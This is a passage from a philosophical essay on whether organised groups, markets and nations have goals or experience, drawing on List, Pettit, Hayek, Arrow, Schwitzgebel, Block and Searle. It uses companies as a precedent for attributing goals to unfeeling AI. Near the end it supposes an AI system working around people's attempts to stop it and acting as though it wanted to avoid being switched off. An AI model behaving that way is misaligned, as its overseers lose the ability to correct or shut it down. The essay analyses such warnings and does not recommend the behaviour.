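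*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* questions whether the rationality of a group's beliefs must depend on its members' rationality even in this looser way. It suggests that systematic feedback between the group's rationality and how some of its members tend to behave is probably enough to remove the mystery about group agency. For instance, a firm's budget rules might correct for its managers' muddled forecasts.

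### From judgments to agents

A company is not an agent merely because its judgments differ from its members'. Three friends could choose a restaurant by voting separately on each premise, and nobody would think the group had become an agent. List's case for realism about group agency therefore rests on his further claim that social scientists cannot explain what some organised groups do without treating them as agents. He moves from this claim to realism by the general principle that if we need to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property.

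List compares the case for group agents with our reasons for believing in electromagnetic fields. Nobody has seen one, but physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without them, and that is a good reason to think they exist unless a better theory comes along. He applies this reasoning to states as well as firms. Scholars often model the Cold War as a game between two rational players, the United States and the Soviet Union, even though each contained millions of people who disagreed with one another. In his view, disagreement inside a group doesn't count against its agency as long as we can't explain what the group does without treating it as an agent.

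List excludes unorganised collections of people for the same reason. Treating the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as one agent explains nothing. He also excludes workers on strike, although they act together and may share an intention.

The weak point is the claim that we need to attribute goals to groups. Alchian and Becker predicted how a population of firms would respond to higher wages or prices without attributing a goal to any of them. Roth argues more generally that such an argument is only as good as the theory it relies on, which has to be better than its rivals and convincing enough to outweigh the strong intuition that groups don't have minds. Well-established physical theories may have no serious rival, but social science has plenty of theories that mention only individuals. Even when a firm builds up stock before an announced tax, which a population of random sellers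 would not do, its managers' bonuses might explain the behavior.

Roth finds another argument in Pettit's examples, one that starts from the members' point of view. Members of a party or a firm who want to get something done need the group to take consistent positions, whether or not any social scientist is studying them, so doubts about social science don't affect the argument. But Roth thinks Pettit still has to explain why it is rational for each employee to go along with losing a pay rise when all of them oppose losing it. Perhaps each expects to gain more over the years from a company that keeps to its decisions than she loses this time, although that will not be true of every member of every group.

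### French and Tollefsen

Peter French argued for corporate agency as early as 1979, without using the voting puzzle. He based his argument on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises this structure as an organisational chart and a set of rules for making corporate decisions. Together they turn the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. In one of French's examples, three executives of the oil company Gulf vote on whether it should join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for his vote. But if they followed the company's rules and the decision fits its established policy, we can truly describe the same events as Gulf joining the cartel for Gulf's reasons.

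French's account locates a company's goals in its policies and the rules for applying them, so a claim about those goals can be checked against something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. The account is less helpful for deciding whether the redescription is more than a manner of speaking. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez objected that corporate acts always originate in the members. In later work, which Fourie also describes, he argued that only beings with conscious minds literally have intentions, so corporations have them only in an as-if sense. List's definition of an agent does not require consciousness, so this part of the dispute depends on whether a group agent has to be conscious.

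Deborah Tollefsen's version, first published in 2002, is closer to List's, and List credits her with an implicit form of his argument. She too starts from our success in explaining what organisations do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. But Tollefsen is an interpretivist, and she agrees with Dennett on a point where List disagrees with him. She holds that if we can reliably interpret a company this way across many situations, there is no further question about whether it really has the goals. List treats such success only as evidence that it does.

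List and an interpretivist could disagree about a company whose behaviour looked purposeful for years but turned out to be the work of one dominant founder, whose board approved whatever he proposed. List could conclude that the company had never been an agent in its own right. An interpretivist would find that harder to say, since interpreting the company as an agent had worked. Roth finds it awkward that List and Pettit use Dennett's intentional stance to defend a robust realism, because he reads Dennett as treating attributions of agency as instruments for prediction.

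### A convenient summary

In the example, none of the employees wanted the guard, yet the statement "the company wants the guard" correctly predicts that the company will buy one. The statement therefore can't mean that most of the employees wanted it. This rules out the simplest form of the most familiar objection, which is that talk of a group's goal merely summarises what its members want.

Kirk Ludwig has worked out a more careful alternative in two books on collective action, published in 2016 and 2017. He analyses "we lifted the piano" as meaning that there was one event, that each of us was an agent of it, and that nobody else was. On this analysis only individuals act, even though the sentence seems to describe a group doing something. Companies are harder to analyse this way, because a company can sign a lease through the act of a single officer. Ludwig explains this by proxy agency.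 The people involved have given the officer a role and accept that what she does in that role counts as the company's act, so facts about individuals still explain what the company does.

List and Pettit could accept much of this and reply that it concerns what groups do, while the discursive dilemma concerns what they judge. No employee judges that the company should give up the pay rise. But a defender of Ludwig can answer that each employee has views on the premises and intends to go along with whatever the procedure delivers. Anyone who knows these views and intentions can work out that the company will buy the guard, without mentioning a goal of the company. This answer seems right, since List and Pettit themselves hold that the group's attitudes depend wholly on what its members contribute.

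Even so, we would lose something by dropping the group's goal. Of the 64 possible combinations of views on the factory board, 16 lead it to build under the premise-based procedure. A rival manufacturer who learns that the company has decided to build can predict that it will look for land and hire contractors, without knowing which of the 16 the board holds. The goal captures what those 16 combinations have in common, as the order does in Dennett's example of the stockbroker. Ludwig and List can make the same prediction and still disagree about whether such a pattern makes the group something that exists in addition to its members.

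### Spiegel's alternative

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, thinks that List and Pettit have the wrong kind of theory, and contrasts their arguments with the work of Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies cooperation in children and apes. Tomasello thinks that human cooperation evolved in two steps. Early humans had to hunt together or starve, and they became able to form a common goal with a partner, each knowing his own role and the other's. Much later, about 150,000 years ago, as groups grew too large for everyone to know everyone, people began to coordinate through shared norms.

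When chimpanzees hunt monkeys, they position themselves around the prey, but on Tomasello's reading each is trying to catch the monkey for itself, like people who run to the same shelter in a storm. Humans hunting an antelope together, by contrast, have a common goal, but according to Spiegel it is still the individual hunters who have that goal. She reads Tomasello's references to a plural agent as shorthand, and thinks we should read talk of a company's intentions the same way.

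Spiegel argues that a simpler description does not prove that the thing described exists. Thermodynamics describes a gas more simply than a theory of its particles does, but it reduces to that theory. She also complains that List and Pettit give no example of a group that we can describe better without reference to individuals. A monopolist seems to be one, since the textbook forecast of how it responds to a tax leaves out everyone who works there. Her analogy also supports a milder conclusion than the one she draws, because a gas has a temperature even though the motion of its particles fully accounts for it. If a company's goals reduce to facts about its members in the same way, they could be just as real.

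Spiegel's objection to the argument from the impossibility theorem is stronger. She asks why, if no acceptable rule can combine the members' judgments into consistent ones, we should conclude that the group has developed "a mind of its own", as *Group Agency* puts it. We could instead say that the attempt to form a group view has failed, or relax the conditions until a rule works. The theorem doesn't prove that group agents exist. But List and Pettit do relax the conditions, by dropping systematicity in favour of the premise-based procedure. The dispute is about whether to describe the resulting group as an agent whose judgments differ from its members', as they do, or as individuals who have explicitly or tacitly assented to an outcome, as Spiegel does. Her last objection concerns the justice of punishing a company for what particular people in it did, which is a separate question from whether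 the company has goals.

Tomasello's account fits the antelope hunters well, and List can agree, since he doesn't count every joint activity as the work of a group agent. The employees who lose their pay rise are a harder case for Spiegel. They share a willingness to be bound by the company's decisions, but not a goal of buying the guard. That willingness would have led them to accept the pay rise just as readily if one more person had doubted the danger.

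## Does a market want anything?

Unlike the employees who lost their pay rise, who had accepted that their company's decisions would bind them, traders in a market have not agreed to be bound by collective decisions. This makes the market a poor candidate for a group agent. But a market does much more than a crowd of pedestrians. It adjusts to shortages that few of its members know about, and it often reaches a result that a planner would have been pleased with. It is therefore worth testing against List's three conditions, which concern beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them.

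### Prices and scattered knowledge

The best evidence for the first condition is that prices combine knowledge that no single person has. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), using the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. A can manufacturer uses less tin because it costs more, and does not need to know which of the two happened, or where. Other users switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, and tens of thousands of people end up saving tin although only a handful know why. A single mind with all the information might have told them to do much the same. Hayek explained that this works because the traders' "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap", and he stressed that nobody had designed the system.

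A price carries information about scarcity, roughly as a thermometer carries information about heat. It is less clear that the price is a belief of the market. A belief guides whoever holds it, but the price of tin guides can manufacturers rather than the market. Hayek gives a reason for doubt in his criticism of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who assumed that the value of consumer goods implies the value of the materials that go into them. Hayek replied that one fact implies another only for a mind that has both. A firm's accountant can compare the sales forecast with the production plan and notice that they conflict. The nearest equivalent in a market is a trader who notices that tin costs more in one port than in another and ships some there for her own gain. People in a market have no reason to correct a mismatch if none of them can profit from it.

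The market has a weaker claim to the capacity to act. Traders buy and sell, and their trades move the price. An exchange can halt trading or expel a member, but it is an organisation with a board and a rulebook, so it is a separate candidate for agency from the market.

People who credit a market with a goal usually point to its results, which look as if someone had aimed at them. Prices tend to settle where supply equals demand, which economists call equilibrium, and goods tend to go to those who will pay the most for them.

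### Traders that bid at random

In an experiment published in 1993, Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of this order depends on the traders' intelligence. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley 2012) describes the design. Twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers, traded an unnamed good. Each seller had a private cost for every unit she could sell, each buyer had a private value for every unit he could buy, and each kept the difference between that figure and the price. Any trader could call out a price at any time. When a buyer's bid met a seller's offer, the two traded at whichever price had been called first, and all other bids and offers were cancelled.

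In some markets the traders were business students. In others they were computer programs that picked prices at random from 1 to 200, with no memory or strategy. Some programs could pick any price in that range, while others could not pick a price that would lose them money, so a seller whose unit cost 34 picked a number between 34 and 200. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that this rule took one line of code.

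The main measure was efficiency, meaning the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total they could have made. The students and the random programs that could not make a loss both reached about 99 percent. The random programs without that limit reached at most about 90 percent, and their prices never settled. Sunder says that he and Gode spent months looking for a programming error that would explain the result, and found many errors but none that changed it.

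The rules of the auction explain much of what happened. In one of these markets, supply equaled demand at a price of about 84. A buyer who values a unit at 150 makes high bids more often than one who values it at 60, and so tends to trade sooner. Sellers with low costs also tend to trade early. The pairs who can still trade near the end of a session have values and costs close to 84, so they trade near that price, even though it isn't written into the program or given to any trader.

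Researchers can easily mistake such effects for strategy. When an experimenter bans prices above a certain ceiling, human traders behave differently even if the ceiling still allows the equilibrium price. Economists had assumed the traders were adapting their strategies to the ceiling. But Ladley reports that when Gode and Sunder repeated these experiments with random traders in 2004, five of the seven known effects of price controls still appeared.

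However, *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can miss the equilibrium by a wide margin when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Suppose every seller has a cost of 100, every buyer values a unit at 200, and there are more units for sale than buyers want. Competition among sellers should push the price down to 100. But a random seller never asks for less than 100 and usually asks for a good deal more, so the average price stays too high however long trading lasts. Cliff and Bruten then built traders with a very simple form of machine learning, and these came significantly closer to the human results.

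In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat deny that the random traders' prices converge. They found that the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. They also dispute Gode and Sunder's description of the no-loss rule as a budget limit that the market imposes. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding money she does not have, but not from bidding more than a unit is worth to her, because it has no information about that value. A trader who always refuses a loss is therefore already acting in her own interest, at least to a small degree.

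These objections seem right, and they weaken the claim that traders' intelligence hardly matters. But they don't support attributing a goal to the market itself. Individual traders do the learning and refuse to make a loss, while the auction is still just a set of rules for matching their bids. It can distribute goods almost perfectly although nothing in it represents a good distribution, so an orderly outcome does not prove that a system has a goal.

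### Three investors and an interest rate

The wishes of the people in a market may not combine into a single overall preference. This is a problem for the view that the market's goal is simply what those people want on the whole, so that "the market wants lower interest rates" sums up the wishes of investors. Suppose that a central bank can cut, hold or raise its interest rate, and that three investors rank these options as follows.

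| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Cut | Hold | Raise |
| Emil | Hold | Raise | Cut |
| Farah | Raise | Cut | Hold |

Farah has bet that the rate will move, so she likes a hold least. Dina and Farah prefer a cut to a hold, and Dina and Emil prefer a hold to a rise. Emil and Farah prefer a rise to a cut, although a group with consistent preferences that ranked a cut above a hold and a hold above a rise would prefer a cut to a rise. Whatever the bank does, two of the three would rather it did something else. As in the discursive dilemma, the majority is inconsistent even though each member is consistent, but here the conflict is between preferences instead of judgments.

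In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem applies to any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, when two or more people rank three or more options. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two; and no member's preferences always prevail.

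The theorem applies to markets only in part, because Arrow's rules use rankings and ignore how much each person cares, while prices reflect how much people will pay. If Dina would gain a million from a cut and the other two would each lose a thousand, the three could be said to favour a cut on balance. But this weighs preferences by money, so anyone who uses "what investors want" in this sense should say that it mostly means what the richest investors want.

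### Two shoppers who do not add up to one

Even when every buyer is rational, a market's total demand does not generally behave like the demand of one consumer with stable tastes. Economists have often treated a whole economy as one such consumer, which would give market demand something like a goal.

Suppose Rita owns 20 units of rice and Finn owns 12 units of fish. Rita likes her meals with three parts rice to one part fish, and Finn likes his with one part rice to three parts fish. Each sells what they own at the going price and buys as many of their preferred meals as they can afford. Fish always costs 1 per unit.

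| Price of rice | Rita buys | Finn buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 rice, 5 fish | 3 rice, 9 fish | 18 rice, 14 fish |
| 3 | 18 rice, 6 fish | 2 rice, 6 fish | 20 rice, 12 fish |

When the price of rice triples, the pair buy more of it, because the higher price makes Rita richer and she spends her money on meals that are mostly rice. No single rational shopper with their joint property would choose as they do. At the first price, they chose 18 rice and 14 fish when 20 rice and 12 fish would have cost the same. At the second price, they switched to 20 rice and 12 fish, even though their original choice would have been cheaper.

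Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a far more general result in the early 1970s about excess demand, the amount by which what people want to buy exceeds what they have available to sell. Almost any pattern of excess demand could come from some group of rational consumers, provided that small price changes have small effects, only relative prices matter, people's purchases are worth exactly as much as their sales, and no price is close to zero. The consumers' rationality therefore places almost no restriction on what the market as a whole does. One exception is a market in which everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions whatever their income, because together they would behave like one consumer.

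The rice market also casts doubt on the goal people most readily attribute to markets, balancing supply and demand. At a price of 3, Rita and Finn want exactly the 20 units of rice that exist. At a price of 4 they want slightly more than 20, and at a price of 2 slightly less. If sellers raise the price when rice is short and lower it when rice is left over, any small move away from 3 will grow. By the functional standard, balance at that price is not a goal of this market, because the price does not return to 3 after a disturbance. Such cases may be rare in practice, and laboratory markets with human traders usually settle, but whether a market settles depends on the tastes and property of its traders.

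Alan Kirman argued in a 1992 article, *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, that economists had no good justification for replacing everyone in an economy with a single imaginary consumer, the "representative individual". Even if this individual's choices match the totals in past data, it may respond to a new tax differently from the real population. It may also prefer one policy to another when every real person prefers the opposite, so a government that set out to please it could make everybody worse off. Some models of this kind may forecast well enough for a particular purpose, which is how Friedman would have judged them, but this would not show that anyone or anything has the preferences the model describes.

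### A market that nobody can exploit

Anyone could drain money from an agent with the three investors' majority preferences. It would pay a little each time to swap a hold for a cut, the cut for a rise, and the rise for a hold, which is where it began. Several theorems build on this idea to show, roughly, that a system nobody can exploit must choose as if it were maximising a single measure of value, called a utility function. Competitive markets are hard to exploit, so it may seem that they must have a utility function too.

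John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) rejects this inference. Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, compares a market to a committee that changes nothing without unanimous consent. If one member cares only about having pepperoni on a pizza and the other only about mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. No series of changes it accepts can bring it back to where it started, but its preferences are incomplete because it does not rank the two pizzas.

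Wentworth adds that a market's choices depend on who owns what, which outsiders cannot infer from prices. Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) illustrates this with two traders: Alice, who favours peppers, and Bob, who favours mushrooms. In a smaller version of the example, Alice scores what she owns as peppers × peppers × mushrooms, and Bob scores what he owns as peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms. Alice has 12 crates of peppers and 2 of mushrooms, and Bob has 3 of peppers and 2 of mushrooms. When a crate of mushrooms costs three crates of peppers, both are content not to trade. An outsider then offers six crates of peppers for one of mushrooms, which would raise Alice's score from 288 to 324 but lower Bob's from 12 to 9. A market in which Alice owns nearly everything will accept the offer, and one in which Bob does will refuse it, even though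 both markets had the same price before the offer.

Soares objects that a market like this misses free gains. Suppose it receives two offers. In the first, Alice loses one crate of peppers and Bob gains two of mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three crates of peppers and Bob loses two of mushrooms. Alice would veto the first and Bob the second, but accepting both would leave them two crates of peppers better off between them, and they could take one each.

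Wentworth came to agree, and *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) withdraws his earlier claim. It argues that traders have reason to sign contracts in advance, each giving up some vetoes in return for others, until the group chooses as a single utility maximiser would. It asks economists who deny that markets behave this way why they have not made money by arranging the missing contracts. Elliott Thornley, whose work had prompted the post, replied in a comment that an agent that looks ahead can collect such gains while its preferences stay incomplete. The agent only has to avoid any series of trades when another available series would end better by some of its standards and worse by none.

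The 2019 argument fits actual markets better than its withdrawal does. The contracts would require traders to find one another, agree on which offers are likely, and keep their promises, but most traders in a world market are strangers. Soares himself accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding exploitation. Traders who did bind themselves to a joint plan would turn their market into something like a firm, which Jensen and Meckling described as a meeting point for contracts.

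The weaker part of Wentworth's argument is the premise that nobody can exploit a market. Ladley describes experiments in which people traded an asset whose value fell as fewer payouts remained. They often paid too much early on, and then the price crashed. Anyone who sold early could have profited at the others' expense.

These formal results do not rule out that a market is an agent. List's definition does not require a utility function, and people have incomplete and sometimes circular preferences too. A firm's directors can also have circular preferences as a group, but the firm, unlike a market, has a procedure for settling on one option and staff who then carry it out.

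### Which statements survive translation

Many statements about markets remain useful when we restate them as claims about prices and incentives. We can check whether a statement does by asking what would show the restated claim to be false.

| What people say | Restated | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The market punishes debt | Lenders charge a government more interest if it borrows more | Borrowing rises, little else changes, and the interest rate stays put |
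| The market is nervous | Traders are paying more than usual for protection against large price swings | Such protection is cheap |
| The market wants a rate cut | Share prices will rise if the central bank makes an unexpected cut | Share prices fall after such a cut |
| The market was disappointed by the budget | Prices fell after the budget | Nothing, if the speaker says this after every fall |

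The last statement resembles what Dennett said about his lectern, in that the speaker saw what happened and then chose a feeling to fit. The speaker could improve the statement by naming a measure that investors had expected and did not get. We could then check whether prices had risen earlier in expectation of it.

Lenders who charge an indebted government more are covering the risk that it will not repay them, and most would be content for it to go on borrowing at the higher rate. Calling this punishment suggests that they want the government to behave differently, as a parent who punishes a child does. The two readings lead to different forecasts. If the bond market literally demanded spending cuts, it would hold out for them and turn down a high interest rate offered in their place, but investors who care only about their return will buy the bonds once the rate is high enough. "The creditors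 demand spending cuts" may be literally true of a committee of creditors, because it can meet, agree on terms and refuse a tempting offer on behalf of its members.

Statements that attribute a lasting purpose to a market, such as "the market is determined to bring down the government", are unjustified unless the speaker can point to an organised group of traders with that aim. Experiments on stock market metaphors suggest that the choice of verb can also affect listeners.

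### The market as a control case

A market can show how much apparently purposeful behaviour occurs without a goal, much as the control group in a drug trial shows how many patients recover without the drug. Gode and Sunder's auction is especially useful for this comparison because its programmers know everything in it. The auction reaches much the same result from many starting points, so the same behaviour in another system is not enough to show that the system has a goal.

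Responding to a future event is better evidence of a goal, since random bidders would do nothing about a tax that has not yet begun. A real market would respond. If a government announces a tax on tin for next year, traders will buy tin now and the price will rise early. Because each trader buys for her own profit, this can happen without the market having a plan.

A company differs from a market in that its parts may accept losses to benefit the whole. The board may instruct one division to sell to another at a loss because the company as a whole will earn more. The board's budget records that purpose, and managers can find another way to serve it if the first arrangement fails. A trader in a market will not sell at a loss to increase the traders' combined earnings unless somebody pays her to.

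## Does a group agent have to feel anything?

A company more plausibly has goals than a market does, but it is a precedent for attributing goals to an unfeeling machine only if the company itself feels nothing and something that feels nothing can have a goal. Philosophers have challenged both assumptions. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a large group of people may well be conscious. John Searle thought that nothing without consciousness really wants anything, and Raimo Tuomela thinks that a group has only the goals people attribute to it.

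### Awareness and experience

*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) begins by distinguishing two things that people call consciousness, awareness and experience. An agent is aware of a fact if it has the information and can use and report it. Experience means feeling something, such as a headache. List thinks that groups literally have awareness. For instance, we can ask what the FBI is aware of in an investigation. He also thinks his university has something like sleep, because its offices close for the vacation and its mail servers send automatic replies, although a scandal in the press would make it active again.

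To decide whether the FBI feels anything, we still need what List calls a bridge principle, a rule linking how a system functions to what it experiences. The candidate principles give different answers about companies. Under one of them, a system is conscious if it represents its own mental states, which a company could do by keeping a record of what its board believes and intends. List objects that most animals would probably not count as conscious under this principle, because they may be unable to think about their own experiences.

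Global workspace theory holds that consciousness requires a central exchange that gathers information from specialised parts and sends it to all of them. A company that briefs every department each morning might meet this requirement. Christian List suspects that the theory explains only awareness and includes experience only by assumption.

### Why companies score low

List relies instead on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another, so that it can't be split into two nearly independent parts. The measure of this is a quantity called Φ (phi). Calculating Φ involves finding the split across which the two parts affect each other least, allowing for their size, and then summing the uncertainty that randomizing each part's state would add to the other part's next state. The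 theory is controversial, and List takes his explanation of it from one of its critics, Scott Aaronson.

Suppose a company has two divisions of 50 people, and each sends the other a single yes-or-no report every day. If the first division began to act at random, this could affect the second only through the report. It would therefore add at most one bit of uncertainty, as much as there is in a coin toss, to what the second division does next. The same is true in the other direction, so Φ for the whole company is at most two bits, however much people talk within each division.

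Real companies have more links than this, but List gives three reasons to expect their Φ to be low. First, they too divide into fairly self-contained units. Second, even a board of directors would keep some order if part of it began to act at random, because the other directors would respond sensibly and follow procedure. Third, most of a company's information processing takes place inside its members' heads. He concludes that a typical organisation's Φ is far below that of a rat or a mouse.

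The second reason seems weaker than the other two. Φ measures how much one part's behaviour depends on the other's, not how well it copes. Directors who listened carefully to an erratic colleague might respond sensibly but differently each time, which would raise Φ. But a single weak connection makes Φ low, so for a company with loosely connected divisions the first reason is enough on its own.

Tononi's theory also contains an exclusion postulate. When one integrated system lies inside another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. Since a human brain presumably has a much higher Φ than any company, the employees' consciousness would rule out the company's.

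Aaronson objects that integrated information theory makes consciousness too easy to achieve. He describes a hypothetical system that does difficult but mechanical arithmetic and has a very high Φ, yet shows no sign of intelligence. List answers that his own argument only requires a high Φ to be necessary for a high degree of consciousness, not sufficient. This deals with Aaronson's example, but the evidence for the weaker claim comes from brains. For example, when people lose consciousness, a magnetic pulse to the cortex no longer sets off a complex and widespread response. That is a good reason to think brains need integration to be conscious, but a weaker reason to think all systems do.

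### What List concludes about moral standing

List tentatively answers his title's question with "(close to) nothing". He uses this answer to fill a gap in *Group Agency*, where he and Pettit argued that companies should answer for what they do but should not have the same rights as people. Critics asked how this could be fair if companies and people are agents in the same sense. List suggests that only a being capable of experience matters morally for its own sake. On this view, an oil company can be responsible for a spill, but any right it has must be justified by what the right does for individuals.

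On List's view, companies have a claim to a right only if it serves the interests of individual people. The right to make contracts easily meets this condition, but free speech is a harder case. In *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court held that the government could not restrict companies' spending on political campaigns. List's condition would require showing that this freedom benefits individual people.

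If List is right, companies are agents with real goals and almost no experience, so the argument from precedent survives in its strongest form. His account of moral standing also removes one reason for resisting talk of machines' goals, because warning that an AI system is pursuing a goal does not imply that anybody owes it sympathy. In his later paper on AI, List says there might be a case for giving conscious AI systems a stronger moral status, but he considers this very hypothetical.

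### Could the United States be conscious?

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses materialists, who think we are conscious because of how the matter in us is organised. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious. They would probably say the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies, such as the two kinds Schwitzgebel imagines.

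The first is a squid-like animal whose brain is spread across a thousand limbs. It can detach the limbs and send them across the sea while they keep thinking together by exchanging light signals. The second looks like a woolly mammoth, but its head and hump contain ten million insects whose interactions let it hold conversations and enjoy Shakespeare. A conscious being can have gaps between its parts if the squid is conscious, and its parts can be animals with their own nervous systems if the mammoth is. If rabbits are conscious too, a being does not need to be very clever to be conscious.

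Schwitzgebel then asks what materialists could say the United States lacks. It responds flexibly to threats, its army goes around mountains rather than into them, and its census counts its own population. Its people also exchange a great deal of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If even 1/300 of what these cells receive counts as information from other people, the United States also has about 10¹⁴ connections.

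List replies that Schwitzgebel uses "integration" in a looser sense than Tononi's theory does. For example, employees of the company with two divisions could exchange any amount of information within each division without raising Φ above two bits.

Schwitzgebel, however, has a good answer to the exclusion postulate. An election with enough voters and ballot measures might integrate more information than a voter's brain. Under the postulate, the arrival of a single postal ballot would then make every voter unconscious, even though they all went on talking and acting as before.

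The philosopher David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from those of individual people. This resembles List's third reason. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may come mostly from its visual system, which passes the result to the rest of the brain, yet nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that rabbits see.

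In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer looks for a principle that would let materialists avoid that conclusion. In his reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objects that the principle seems ad hoc and may not exclude every existing group. But he is unsure whether he has given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious or only challenged materialists to explain why it isn't. He also says he does not know whether Exxon-Mobil would be conscious too.

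If Exxon-Mobil is conscious, it is not a mindless agent, and companies are not evidence that a system without experience can have a goal. They still support a weaker claim, that people can make useful statements about a system's goal before anyone has settled whether it is conscious. For example, a forecast of how a monopolist will respond to a tax does not depend on whether the monopolist feels anything. The weaker claim is enough to answer someone who won't listen to a warning about an AI system until there is proof that the system feels, but not someone who says that a thing which certainly feels nothing cannot have a goal.

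Boden's premise that computers feel nothing would also be in doubt. If materialist criteria for consciousness are loose enough to include a nation, it will be hard to explain why they exclude every sufficiently capable AI system.

### Block's nation of radio operators

Many people find it absurd that a nation could be conscious, and Ned Block's *The China Brain* (1978) uses this reaction to argue against functionalism, the theory that mental states are just the roles they play in a system. Block imagines that a billion people in China agree to run a human mind for an hour. Each has a two-way radio and one simple rule. For example, when satellites display the letter G and a certain input arrives, one citizen sends a certain output and changes the letter to M. The radios control an artificial body, which behaves as you would because the rules together reproduce the way your mind moves from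 one state to another.

Functionalists have to say that this system has feelings, and Block thinks we have good reason to doubt it. He accepts that intuition is a poor guide, since a brain doesn't look capable of feeling either. But we know from our own case that brains can produce experience, and we have no such evidence about crowds with radios. He adds that the body winces because its designers wanted it to copy your winces, so we can explain its wincing without assuming it feels pain.

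Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that a billion people would be far too few. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their estimate that at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 would be needed. Nobody can picture a crowd of that size, so intuitions about it may be weak evidence. This weakens Block's case against functionalism, but it doesn't show that the crowd would feel anything.

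Block doubts that the system has any mental states at all, so he might deny it goals as well as feelings. But his point about copying is a much stronger argument against feelings than against goals. A body that copies your wince need not be in pain. If it copies the way you look for an umbrella, including trying the cupboard after finding the hall stand empty, it will tend to end up with an umbrella, so in the functional sense it is looking for one. If Block is right that the system has no experience, the nation he imagines is a purer example of a goal without experience than any company, although it is not a real one.

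### Searle on real motivation

The precedent also assumes that something can have a goal without being conscious, which John Searle disputed. In his 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligent machines would literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). He concluded that there was no real danger of their rising up and killing us by themselves.

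As Schwitzgebel notes, Searle allowed that something other than a brain could be conscious if it had a brain's causal powers, but he did not say which mechanisms would have them. Searle also accepted that a computer could fly an aeroplane or win at chess without being conscious. But he thought it could not be malicious without being conscious, because a machine that feels nothing cannot really want to hurt anyone.

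Searle may be right about malice, which is plausibly a felt state. But people can warn about misaligned AI without claiming that it is malicious. If an unconscious computer can fly an aeroplane, it can presumably fly it somewhere nobody wants it to go. Searle's conclusion therefore also requires the premise that an unconscious machine will cause serious harm only if a person misuses it. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, says Searle accepts the danger of misuse, and compares computers in this respect with fires and nuclear reactors. Yet fires and reactors also cause harm that nobody intended. Whether a machine might do so by working around people's attempts to stop it depends on how it behaves, which we can't infer from its lack of feeling.

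If Searle is right about motivation, neither a company nor an unfeeling machine literally wants anything, so the strong version of the argument, which relies on companies really having goals, fails. The as-if version survives, because someone who agrees with Searle can still say that a monopolist will behave as though it wanted profit, and can forecast its response to a tax as well as someone who thinks it really wants profit. In the same way, "this system will act as though it wanted to avoid being switched off" could be an accurate warning about a machine with no wants.

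This version leaves more to explain. Searle can explain a company's consistent behaviour by the real intentions of its conscious managers. A machine has no managers inside it, so anyone who predicts its behaviour as if it had intentions needs another reason to expect the pattern to continue.

### Goals that members attribute

Tuomela's position lies between List's and Searle's. Tuomela and Mäkelä (2016), in *Group Agents and Their Responsibility*, hold that groups can act but are not literally agents. On their view, a corporation has "extrinsic" mental states, which people, mainly its members, collectively attribute to it, but lacks the "intrinsic" kind that its members have. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A red traffic light, for example, means "stop" because drivers and the police treat it that way.

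*Social Ontology*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Tuomela's earlier book on the subject, argues that this position is unstable. If people's intentions are real inner states and a group's are only as-if constructions, the group's are arguably not intentions at all. The reviewer thinks that only individuals have intentions, and would welcome that result. But even if the criticism is right, it only moves Tuomela's position closer to Searle's and doesn't refute the as-if version of the argument.

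Derived goals raise a different problem if a system can have no other kind. The philosopher Fred Dretske made a related objection to Schwitzgebel, that a nation's representations depend on other minds, just as a column of mercury measures temperature only because we use it that way. Schwitzgebel answered that citizens are parts of the nation, whereas the people who read a thermometer are outside it. Employees are also parts of their company, so its derived goals at least come from within. An AI system's derived goals would come from its developers and users. If it had no other goals, it could hardly be misaligned, since its goal would be whatever these people took it to be.

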